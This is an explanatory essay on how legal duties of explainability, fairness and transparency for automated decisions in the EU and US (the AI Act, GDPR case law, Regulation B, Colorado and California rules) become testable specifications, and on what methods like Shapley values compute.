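# Explainability, fairness and transparency as legal specifications for machine learning systems

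## Background: how a legal duty becomes a test that a model can pass

Laws in Europe and the United States require explainability, fairness and transparency in automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. An explanation is an account of why a particular decision was made. Transparency means disclosing facts about the system behind the decisions, such as whether an employer uses one, how its maker built it and how often it makes mistakes. A company can disclose all of this without explaining any individual decision. Fairness has no settled definition, but in law it mostly concerns how decisions treat people who differ in characteristics such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability.

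Lawmakers often state these duties in rather general terms. Someone then has to translate them into measurements that engineers can build to, and that person is frequently neither a lawmaker nor a judge.

### Inputs, score, cut-off

A decision model computes a number (the score) from facts about a person (the inputs). The score usually estimates something the organisation cannot yet observe, such as whether a borrower will repay. The organisation picks a cut-off and treats people who score above it differently from people who score below it.

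Suppose a hiring model gives every applicant 20 points, adds 4 for each year of experience and 0.3 for each point on a skills test, and subtracts 1 for each month out of work in the past five years. A woman with six years of experience, a test result of 80 and a ten-month gap scores 20 + 24 + 24 − 10 = 58. The employer interviews only people who score 60 or more, so she hears nothing. Without the gap, she would have scored 68.

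Real models often combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can read off like this. Training sets their weights by adjusting the model until its scores match the outcomes of past cases as closely as possible. If those outcomes are hiring decisions by managers who passed over people with career gaps, the model will subtract points for gaps whether or not they matter to the job.

The cut-off turns a score into a rejection, and the company that sets it is often not the one that built the model. The vendor (or developer) builds the model and supplies it to others. The deployer is the organisation that uses it to make or guide decisions, here the employer. The affected person is the applicant, who has no contract with the vendor and may not know that it exists. A regulator is a public authority that can investigate the companies and order changes or fines. In the example, the vendor decided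 to penalise gaps and the employer set the cut-off at 60, so each can blame the other when the applicant complains.

### What lawmakers want from the duties

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is primarily a law about markets. Lawmakers give their reasons in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles. In the text the Council of the EU published, the first recital states that the Act's purpose is to improve how the internal market functions, promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, and ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

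The more specific recitals, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are closer to the applicant's situation. Recital 57 covers hiring and the management of workers. It justifies strict treatment on the grounds that these systems affect people's careers and livelihoods and may perpetuate historical discrimination, for example against women or disabled people. Recital 58 covers public benefits and credit scoring. It lists among the rights at stake non-discrimination and an effective remedy, which presupposes that people can contest a decision before someone with the power to change it.

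Supervision is another aim. When EU lawmakers amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they defended the public register of certain AI systems as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. They also specified how bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a company's documentation through the market regulator.

These aims require different information. An applicant needs facts about her own case to contest a rejection. Detecting discrimination often requires totals for hundreds or thousands of applicants, which no single applicant can see. A regulator needs records and staff who can read them. A vendor can therefore serve one of these aims well without serving the others at all.

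### Specifications, rules and standards

A specification is a statement of what a system must do, precise enough that someone can check whether the system does it. "The tool returns a score within two seconds" is a specification, but "the tool is fair" does not become one until someone defines "fair" in terms that can be tested.

Lawyers also distinguish between rules and standards. A rule fixes its content in advance. For example, under one rule, if a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group is below 0.8, that counts as evidence of a problem. A standard uses a word like "reasonable" or "meaningful" and leaves whoever applies it later, ultimately a court, to decide what it requires. Rules are easy to check, and two checkers will agree. But a rule with a 0.8 threshold treats ratios of 0.79 and 0.81 differently even though they are nearly the same, and a company can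 raise its ratio above the threshold without addressing what worried the lawmaker. A standard is harder to game and handles unforeseen cases better, but a company acting in good faith may not know whether it complies until a judge rules.

Many legal texts mix rules and standards. The European Commission's *Article 13*, the current text of the AI Act's main transparency provision, requires a vendor to put its name and contact details in the instructions for use. This is a rule, and anyone can check it quickly. The same article sets a standard by requiring a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Conditional duties fall between the two. For example, the instructions must report how the system performs for specific groups of people "when appropriate", so the vendor must first judge whether the duty arises.

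(The word "standard" has a second meaning that matters just as much here: a technical document, such as those that fix the dimensions of a plug. The AI Act relies heavily on these "harmonised standards", and their job is to make open legal wording more rule-like.)

### Four steps from purpose to proof

Four things should be kept distinct: the purpose of the law, its text, the test someone derives from the text, and the document someone produces as proof. Some of the law's meaning can be lost at each stage.

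In the hiring model example, a legislature's purpose might be to stop employers from rejecting women because of their sex, or because of things associated with it, such as career gaps after childbirth. The law it passes requires only that employers ensure that selection tools treat applicants fairly. It doesn't mention career gaps, so a reader cannot tell whether they count. The legislators chose this vague wording, perhaps because a majority would not vote for anything more specific.

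Someone now has to turn the legal text into a test. A court, a regulator, an auditor or a technical committee could do it, but here none of them has, so the vendor's compliance team does. It compares the share of women who reach the cut-off with the share of men, and passes the model if the women's share is at least 0.8 of the men's. Last year 400 men and 400 women applied. At a cut-off of 60, 200 men (50%) and 136 women (34%) get through, so the ratio is 0.68 and the model fails. At a cut-off of 55, 240 men (60%) and 200 women (50%) get through, so the ratio is 0.83 and the model passes. The team runs the test at 55, which some of the vendor's customers do use. The test no longer covers age or disability, and it doesn't check whether a career gap predicts how well a person will do the job.

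The document comes last. It is a one-page certificate that reads "ratio 0.83, passed" and doesn't mention the cut-off. The employer files it and goes on interviewing people who score 60 or more. The woman with 58 points still has no interview, and if she complains, the employer can truthfully say that the tool passed its fairness test.

Nobody in the story lied. The legislators picked the wording; the vendor's staff picked the ratio, the test's cut-off and the certificate's contents; and the employer picked the cut-off it actually uses, but the applicant made none of these choices.

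### What "treated fairly" leaves out

Requirements engineers, who specify what a system must do before anyone builds it, have examined wording like the legislature's. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan system that must ensure that applicants "are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". The paper objects that "treated fairly" could refer to approval rates, wrongful rejections or some other measure. "Financial background" is also ambiguous, since it might include income, employment history or place of residence, any of which can be a proxy for a protected characteristic such as ethnicity.

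In their view, a usable requirement has to specify at least four things: which people it protects, which characteristics must not count in this context, which inputs are justified even though they disadvantage a protected group, and which notion of fairness applies. Their example of a justified input is sight, since a state may refuse to let blind people take a driving test. They think specifying these things is difficult partly because knowledge about fairness is implicit and scattered over many documents, so an engineer has no obvious place to look for them.

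A tester would also need a threshold and a time of measurement, which are not among the four. Groups almost never come out exactly equal, so someone has to decide how large a gap is too large. The time matters because the vendor can test on old data before the sale, or the deployer can test on live decisions every quarter, and the results may differ. The result also depends on which part of the process is tested. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank in which one model checks new customers for money-laundering risk and lawfully uses nationality and place of birth to do so. Its risk score then goes into a second model that sets credit limits. An engineer who inspects only the second model's inputs will not find nationality among them, although it influences that model through the risk score.

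Once all the gaps are filled, the loan requirement might read: "In each calendar quarter, among applicants for consumer loans under €10,000, the approval rate for women, counted after any human review, is at least 90% of the rate for men." A programmer can check whether a system meets this requirement, but a lawyer could dispute nearly every element of it, and it doesn't cover ethnicity.

Ethnicity also raises a practical problem, since a company cannot compare groups if it does not know who belongs to them. EU data protection law restricts the use of such sensitive data. Ramadan and colleagues call this a legal conundrum because the law requires checks for discrimination but discourages companies from collecting the data those checks need. The EU's 2026 amendments ease the problem somewhat by letting deployers, and the makers of systems outside the most strictly regulated category, process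 sensitive data to find and correct bias. They may do so only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, will not do. The new article creates no obligation for these companies to look for bias.

The term "explainable" also leaves several things unspecified. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, group them by source, depth and scope. Source is whether the explanation comes from the process that made the decision or from a second method that observes the model from outside and rationalises afterwards. Depth is whether the explanation covers how the model used the applicant's data or how training produced the model. Scope is whether it justifies one decision or teaches someone how the model behaves in general. Sheh and Monteath think legal compliance requires an explanation from the decision's true source.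 They also note that a company could easily meet this requirement by printing out every number inside a neural network, which would be perfectly accurate but useless.

### The AI Act and its harmonised standards

The AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans a few practices and puts its heaviest duties on two kinds of "high-risk" system. The first kind is stand-alone systems used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act. Proskauer's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) includes recruitment, employee management, education, credit scoring, access to essential services and border management among its examples. The second kind is systems built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system on the Annex III list can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk. The vendor assesses this itself and must document the assessment before the system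 goes on sale, and authorities can ask to see it.

Most of the duties fall on the vendor, which the Act calls the "provider". The provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, document the system, make human oversight possible, make the system suitably accurate and secure, and supply the instructions that Article 13 describes. Deployers have fewer duties: they must follow the instructions, monitor how the system runs, and assign competent people to oversee it.

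Almost all of this wording is open to interpretation, and the Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as documents that "translate legal requirements into technical specifications". The Commission requests the standards, and CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, draft them in a joint committee of experts from industry, academia and civil society. The Commission observes the drafting but does not write the text. It reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The request for the AI Act covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. None of the ten is titled fairness or non-discrimination, and the Act handles bias mainly under data governance.

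Vendors may ignore a harmonised standard, but they have a strong reason to follow it. Under *Article 40* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a system that conforms to a standard with a published reference is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission explains that a public authority that doubts the system then has to prove that it does not conform. So if a committee decides that five listed items of information make a system "sufficiently transparent", a vendor that supplies them is well placed to defend the system against a deployer who still cannot make sense of its output. The committee therefore largely decides how the legal text becomes a test, which is the third of the four steps.

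The committee's work has run late. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows an original deadline of April 2025, which the Commission moved to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to start. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a fast track. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result in its public enquiry can skip the formal vote and go straight to publication, and the drafters address the comments in the next version.

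One standard has completed the process. EN 18286 sets out a quality management system, meaning the procedures by which a company governs, documents and controls its own work. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, records that the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and that its reference in the Official Journal has effect from 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, which requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system. An auditor who finds all the procedures in place learns something useful about how the company works, but little about whether its hiring model disadvantages women. Standards that address that question more directly are taking longer. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 35 of the committee's documents as under development, including the one on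 risk management.

Lawmakers postponed the duties, partly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the Act were both late. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of standards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that Parliament and Council both rejected this in favour of fixed dates. The duties for stand-alone systems will therefore apply in December 2027 even if the standard on some requirement is still a draft. Each vendor will then have to devise its own test for that requirement, much as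 the compliance team did in the hiring example.

Older systems get a further exemption. If a vendor has lawfully sold even one unit of a hiring tool in the EU before 2 December 2027, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The EU set an end date for this exemption, 2 August 2030, only for systems intended for use by public authorities.

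## What the law means by an explanation

The job applicant with 58 points could ask for three different things that people call explanations. She could ask how the tool works, including which facts add or subtract points and where the cut-off is. She could ask for the reasons in her own case, which are that a ten-month career gap took 10 points off her score and she missed the cut-off by 2. Or she could ask for a justification, an argument that the employer was entitled to reject her on that ground, for instance because career gaps predict poor work in this job.

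An employer can supply any one of these without the others. A brochure on how the tool works need not mention her. Accurate reasons can also describe an unlawful decision. For example, "we took off 10 points for your career gap" might be a truthful account of sex discrimination.

The explanation laws in Europe and the United States require companies to describe the system, give reasons for a decision, or do some mixture of the two. None of them requires a company to justify the decision in the notice it sends. The company usually does that later, when it has to defend itself against a claim. It therefore matters a good deal whether the reasons are good enough for the person to see that she has a claim.

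### Europe's argument over a "right to explanation"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

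Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016, in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, that the law would in effect give people a right to ask why an algorithm had made a particular decision about them. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They argued mostly from the text. The GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in recital 71, and recitals are not binding. The European Parliament had wanted the phrase in the articles, but the negotiators left it out. Article 15 also uses the same wording as the articles on what a company must disclose when it first collects data, before it has made any decision. On this reading, people could learn how a system works in general but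 not why it rejected them, and a bank could comply by giving all its customers the same page of text.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected the same year that information is hardly "meaningful" if it does not help someone use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose readings of EU law bind national courts, first dealt with who owes the information. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so in those cases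 the agency owes the information. Otherwise only the lender would owe it, and the lender did not have it.

### The ten-euro phone contract

On 27 February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court addressed the content of the information. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was good. Disclosing the score therefore did not explain the refusal, and CK went to the Austrian data protection authority.

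An Austrian court ruled for CK, finding in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company had not provided meaningful information about the logic of the check or, at the very least, had not properly explained why it couldn't. But the decision did not specify what the company had to disclose. Enforcement fell to Vienna's city council (Antunes, *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, 2025), and the dispute resumed before another court, which asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

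The ECJ held that a person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result (paragraph 66, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. This requires reasons for the individual decision, which makes the narrow 2017 reading hard to maintain. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", a general description of credit scoring would not be enough. Neither would a plausible reason that played no part in the decision, which is the risk when a second method is used to explain the result.

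The Court did not require companies to hand over their algorithms, which they had feared it would. It added that doing so would not be enough anyway, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. According to the headnotes in the Data Protection Hub, the same is true of complex formulas and a full description of every step. These conclusions follow from the purpose the Court gave the right, which is to let people understand and challenge the decision.

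The Court of Justice of the European Union instead suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. A company might tell the job applicant, "Without the ten-month gap you would have scored 68 and we would have interviewed you." The Court said only that this "could" be appropriate, so a company may choose another form of explanation.

A company cannot withhold an explanation just by claiming a trade secret either. If it thinks an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which, rather than the company, weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court set no formula for this weighing, and CK might still not see everything. Section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act had excluded access as a rule where it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the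 GDPR does not allow this. Antunes concludes that laws and practices that treat trade secrets as automatic grounds for refusing access need revision.

CK's case secures only limited protection. Article 22 still covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, so a company can try to avoid it by putting a person at the end of the process. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed to rewrite the article, in a separate package from the AI Act amendments. The proposal would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The right to contest would stay. The same proposal would let companies refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might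 use that argument against someone who wants the reasons for a refusal in order to contest it. The argument should fail, because contesting an automated decision is itself a data protection right, but the lender could still litigate the point.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful" explanations of what part the system played in reaching a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The deployer must provide the explanation, even if the decision was not fully automated. The right therefore covers an applicant rejected by a recruiter who considered the system's score, and this wider coverage is the article's main advance on the GDPR.

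The right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those that run critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can restrict the right. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide it elsewhere, so the GDPR will probably continue to govern explanations of fully automated decisions. The right does not apply if the vendor has judged its own system exempt from the high-risk category.

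It is unclear whether the 2026 amendments postponed Article 86. The Commission's proposal deferred sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that wording it would have been in force since 2 August 2026. But the provision that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the deferred part, so a deployer could argue that there are no high-risk systems to explain until 2 December 2027. If the deployer is wrong, it would have to provide explanations for sixteen months before vendors have to give it the Article 13 instructions for interpreting the output.

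### Principal reasons in American credit

Since the 1970s, applicants turned down by American lenders (an "adverse action") have been entitled to a statement of reasons. This right comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

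The official commentary on Regulation B partly turns this into a specification. It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The reasons must come from factors the lender actually scored, and the commentary describes ways of choosing among them. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people averaged 30 points for income and 20 for time in their job, and the applicant got 28 and 8. The shortfalls are 2 and 12, so time in the job is the first reason. This works well for scorecards that add up points, but it is less obvious how to apply it to a model in which the effect of one input depends on all the others.

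Under the commentary, a lender also need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" in the notice without adding that the residence was too short.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, addressed complex models in two circulars. In 2022, it took the position that a lender cannot use a model if its complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023, it warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on Regulation B's sample form when the real reason is not listed. For example, "purchasing history" is too general if a lender cuts someone's credit because of particular purchases. Both circulars only interpret Regulation B, so lenders would owe specific reasons without them. Circulars are easy to withdraw, and the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May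 2025.

### Colorado extends the idea beyond credit

In May 2026 Colorado replaced a broader AI law from 2024 that had never taken effect. The new act, SB 26-189, dropped the old law's duty of reasonable care against discrimination, along with mandatory impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules*. The remaining duties mostly concern disclosure. If a tool materially influences a decision against someone, for example about a job, a home, a loan or insurance, the deployer has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the tool's role, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill. The person can then request the data, have factual errors corrected and ask for human review. These requirements start on 1 January 2027.

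The legislature left the details to the attorney general, who filed draft rules on 11 August (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law), borrows heavily from credit law. The notice must give the principal reasons "with specificity", so citing internal standards or policies is not enough. The applicant's "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough. So would "health condition information", although a person with three diagnoses would not learn from that which one counted.

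The draft is stricter about what a tool concludes from the data. If an employer's tool guesses an applicant's socioeconomic status from her job history and address, and the guess is a principal reason for rejecting her, the notice must disclose the guess and the data behind it. This may be the most useful rule in the draft, because a list of inputs would not reveal that the employer was judging her class. The draft treats scores similarly. In one example, a landlord doubles a tenant's deposit because of a predicted risk of property damage, and the notice must include the risk score, 82 out of 100, and its basis in rental history and credit score. If a single fact, such as a credit score of 580, led to automatic rejection, the notice must identify it.

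The next provision resembles the CFPB's position on complex models. A deployer does not comply if it cannot explain how the tool influenced the decision, how it used the person's data, or what the principal reasons were. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, from the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips, concludes that employers cannot use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if its vendor cannot produce the principal reasons for an individual output.

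Vendors have a weaker duty than deployers. In the August draft, they "should" include instructions for finding the primary factors behind an output, "as appropriate". The deployer's firm duty therefore depends on information the vendor may not have to provide. Market pressure may close the gap, since a vendor whose customers cannot lawfully use its product has a reason to improve it, but a small landlord alone cannot exert much of that pressure.

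Colorado also treats trade secrets differently from Europe. IRMI's *Colorado Automated Decision Making Law Deployer Obligations* says that the statute lets a deployer withhold a trade secret but requires it to tell the person that it is withholding something. The draft's disclosure rule has no step where a court or regulator examines the secret and decides whether the claim is valid, so CK would have learned only that information was being withheld.

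The August draft has another gap. A deployer that must send a notice under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act or the Fair Credit Reporting Act can use that notice instead, if it adds information about the tool, the data and the person's rights. This makes sense for lenders, because the credit notice already contains principal reasons. But the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs background and credit reports, does not require employers to give principal reasons for their decisions. It requires the employer to identify the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant how to dispute errors in it. The Colorado Department of Law gives the example of an employer that picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview with a tool that uses such a report. The other 77 get the federal notice with the additions, but the employer does not have to tell them the principal reasons.

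### Objections, and the rules Colorado adopted

The department revised the draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Business groups there complained mainly that the rules might conflict with existing laws and left too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. AFSA (2026), a trade association of consumer lenders, had already asked for nine to twelve months without enforcement. It argued that even the lightest option, pairing a federal notice with a Colorado one, means drafting new text, changing lending systems, coordinating with third parties and training staff. The attorney general offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

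The most detailed objections come from the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects to three provisions in particular.

The October draft presumes that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the tool's output and the outcome matches it. Crenshaw says this confuses correlation with causation, and a trained reviewer may indeed reach the same conclusion independently. But the deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, which only the deployer has. Without the presumption, an employer could avoid sending notices by asserting that a human had decided.

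Deployers must also identify the sources of their data by name, including individual data brokers, schools and employers. Crenshaw thinks categories should be enough, because a large deployer with many suppliers may be unable to trace every source. This practical argument is somewhat persuasive, but the statute's text gives the view less support. It requires "types, categories, and sources", and the legislature had little reason to add "sources" if categories were enough.

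The third complaint is that, under the October draft, a person who asks for their data also gets the tool's final score, rank or prediction. Crenshaw warns that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model or commit fraud, and proposes disclosing only the categories of data behind the scores. One person's score reveals very little about a model, though thousands of scores might reveal more. The right to correct errors does not cover scores, so a person who sees a prediction they think is wrong cannot have it changed as an inaccuracy.

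Civil society groups pushed in the opposite direction. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the proposed rules a positive step but joined two other groups in objecting that deployers could use several provisions to evade responsibility. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, made a narrower criticism in a comment that Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises. An applicant who is told only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but if she is told that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can question the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it.

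The department has since adopted its rules, as PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December. The rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, so they apply to automated decisions about existing accounts as well as new loans. They also set out when a company can decline a request for human review. A deployer that planned its notices around the August examples would need to check those notices against the adopted text.

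### California gives more detail to fewer people

California's rules on automated decisions under its consumer privacy law start on the same day as Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the right of access they give people. On request, a business must disclose the purpose of the system, how it processed the person's information to generate the output, the output itself, and how the business used it. The account of the processing includes the "parameters". As written, this offers more than Colorado's notice and covers both the system and the individual case. A separate notice before use describes which categories of information affect the output and what role humans play.

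Far fewer decisions qualify in California, however. A tool counts only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. If a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision, the tool falls outside the rules. In Colorado, the output only needs to have made a real difference to the decision. California also exempts businesses below certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue or data on 100,000 consumers or households, whereas Colorado covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits. Much of the data a bank holds on its borrowers is outside California's privacy law because a federal financial-privacy law already governs it.

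### Could anyone contest "credit score and length of employment"?

Suppose a lender's model gives one point for every 10 points of credit score and one for each month in the current job, up to 24, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 75. An applicant with a credit score of 640 has been in her job for 14 months, so she should score 64 + 14 = 78 and get the loan. But the lender's record shows only 4 months, so the model gives her 68 and the lender refuses.

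Her notice gives the principal reasons as "credit score and length of employment". Both are true, and both would count as specific under Colorado's August draft. Under federal credit law, the commentary permits phrases like "length of employment", but "credit score" is more doubtful because the regulation rejects a bare statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. She thinks 14 months is not very long and assumes the lender wants two years. She is the one person who would recognise the mistake immediately, but nothing in the notice suggests there is one.

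She can find out, because Colorado's notice must explain how to request her data. If she requests it, she will see the 4 and can correct it and ask for reconsideration. The notice therefore makes a challenge possible, but she has to check her data without any particular reason to suspect an error.

The August draft is inconsistent on whether she should get the numbers straight away. It requires the notice to disclose a person's score when a score was a principal reason, which arguably covers the 640. But in its sample notices, a bank cites a customer's "credit score" and an employer cites a "technical assessment score" without giving either figure. The sample for a homebuyers' grant is much better because the applicant learns from it that her income is above the programme's limit of $75,000. Someone who earns $60,000 would know at once that something had gone wrong.

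The European standard would probably have helped the borrower more, since a list of two inputs does not describe how the lender used them. If the lender followed the Court's suggestion, it might tell her that 11 months in her job would have been enough, and she would see the error. But a credit score of 710 would also have been enough. If the lender reported only that, she would spend a year improving her credit score. The Court did not specify which variation a company should choose.

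If the record had been right, she might instead argue that the lender shouldn't count months in the current job, because doing so may disadvantage people who have recently returned from parental leave. To make that case, she would need to know how much this factor counts and how it affects other applicants. None of these laws requires the lender to include that information in the notice.

One reason to keep notices short is that people skip long ones. Another is that a points-based model often has no fixed requirement to quote, because the number of months of employment needed depends on the rest of the application. But the lender always knows what it recorded, and printing "length of employment: 4 months" would take no more room and would disclose nothing about the model.

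## What explanation methods compute, and how far that meets the law

A lender that has to give reasons for a refusal must get them from its model. If the model is simple enough, a person can read the reasons directly from it. Otherwise the lender runs a second method on the finished model to compute a post-hoc explanation. The usual choices are Shapley values, LIME and counterfactual explanations. Shapley values and LIME are feature attributions, which assign each input a positive or negative contribution to the score. Counterfactual explanations describe what would have had to differ for the lender to say yes.

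Each approach computes something different, so a lender can apply all of them correctly and still get different reasons for the same refusal, even with a very simple model.

### A model simple enough to read

Suppose a lender gives applicants 10 points for every $10,000 of income and 5 points for each year in their current job. It subtracts 1 point for each percentage point of card use, the share of their credit card limit that they have borrowed. It approves anyone who scores at least 40. One applicant earns $40,000, has been in her job for 2 years and uses 60% of her limit. She scores 40 + 10 − 60 = −10, so the lender rejects her application.

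The scorecard shows her and everyone else how the model computes scores. With the three weights, she can check the arithmetic, see how much a wrong entry in her record lowered her score, and work out what her score would have been with a different income. Short decision trees and lists of if-then rules allow the same.

But the scorecard doesn't determine the principal reasons the applicant was refused, which American credit law requires the lender to state. She lost 60 points for card use, more than for any other factor, though the average applicant loses 50 for it. Whether a factor counts as a reason for her refusal depends on whom the lender compares her with.

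| | Income | Time in job | Card use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | $40,000 (40 points) | 2 years (10) | 60% (−60) | −10 |
| Average of all applicants | $60,000 (60) | 4 years (20) | 50% (−50) | 30 |
| Average of narrowly approved applicants | $45,000 (45) | 8 years (40) | 45% (−45) | 40 |
| Her shortfall against all applicants | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Her shortfall against the narrowly approved | 5 | 30 | 15 | 50 |

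Against all applicants, income comes first. Against the people the lender only just approved, job length comes first and income hardly matters.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the part of the Regulation B commentary that deals with notices, allows the lender to select reasons using either comparison, or any other method whose results are substantially similar to either. This gives lenders a lot of room, because the two comparisons can produce opposite orders. The comment does not require the lender to tell the applicant which comparison it used. The choice affects only the order of the reasons when there are three factors and the lender lists them all, but it determines which reasons the applicant sees when there are 30 factors and the notice gives four.

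The same thing happens in more realistic models. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant with a recent serious missed payment and card use of 53%. When the applicant is compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, the missed payment contributes most to the gap. Card borrowing contributes most when the comparison is with passing applicants who have more similar payment histories and whose card use averages 27%. The model and the applicant's record are the same in both cases. Both comparison groups passed, so a rule requiring lenders to compare with approved applicants would not determine which factor ranks first.

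### Shapley values

Shapley values measure how much each input moved a score away from a typical one. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on Shapley values that is now very widely used.

The calculation starts from the average score, as if the lender knew nothing about the applicant. It then reveals her inputs one at a time and records how far the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which inputs came before, so the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average. For an input i, the formula is:

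φᵢ = Σ over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is each possible set of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in that set, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change in expected score from revealing i after the inputs in S.

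In the scorecard the order makes no difference, because each input adds its points regardless of the others. For models like this, Lundberg and Lee show that an input's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average. The applicant gets −20 for income, −10 for job length and −10 for card use, which account for the whole drop from 30 to −10. These are the shortfalls against the average for all applicants with the sign reversed, so in this simple case SHAP and one of the CFPB's two comparisons are the same calculation. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes measuring from a reference point among acceptable applicants instead, which is closer to the CFPB's other comparison.

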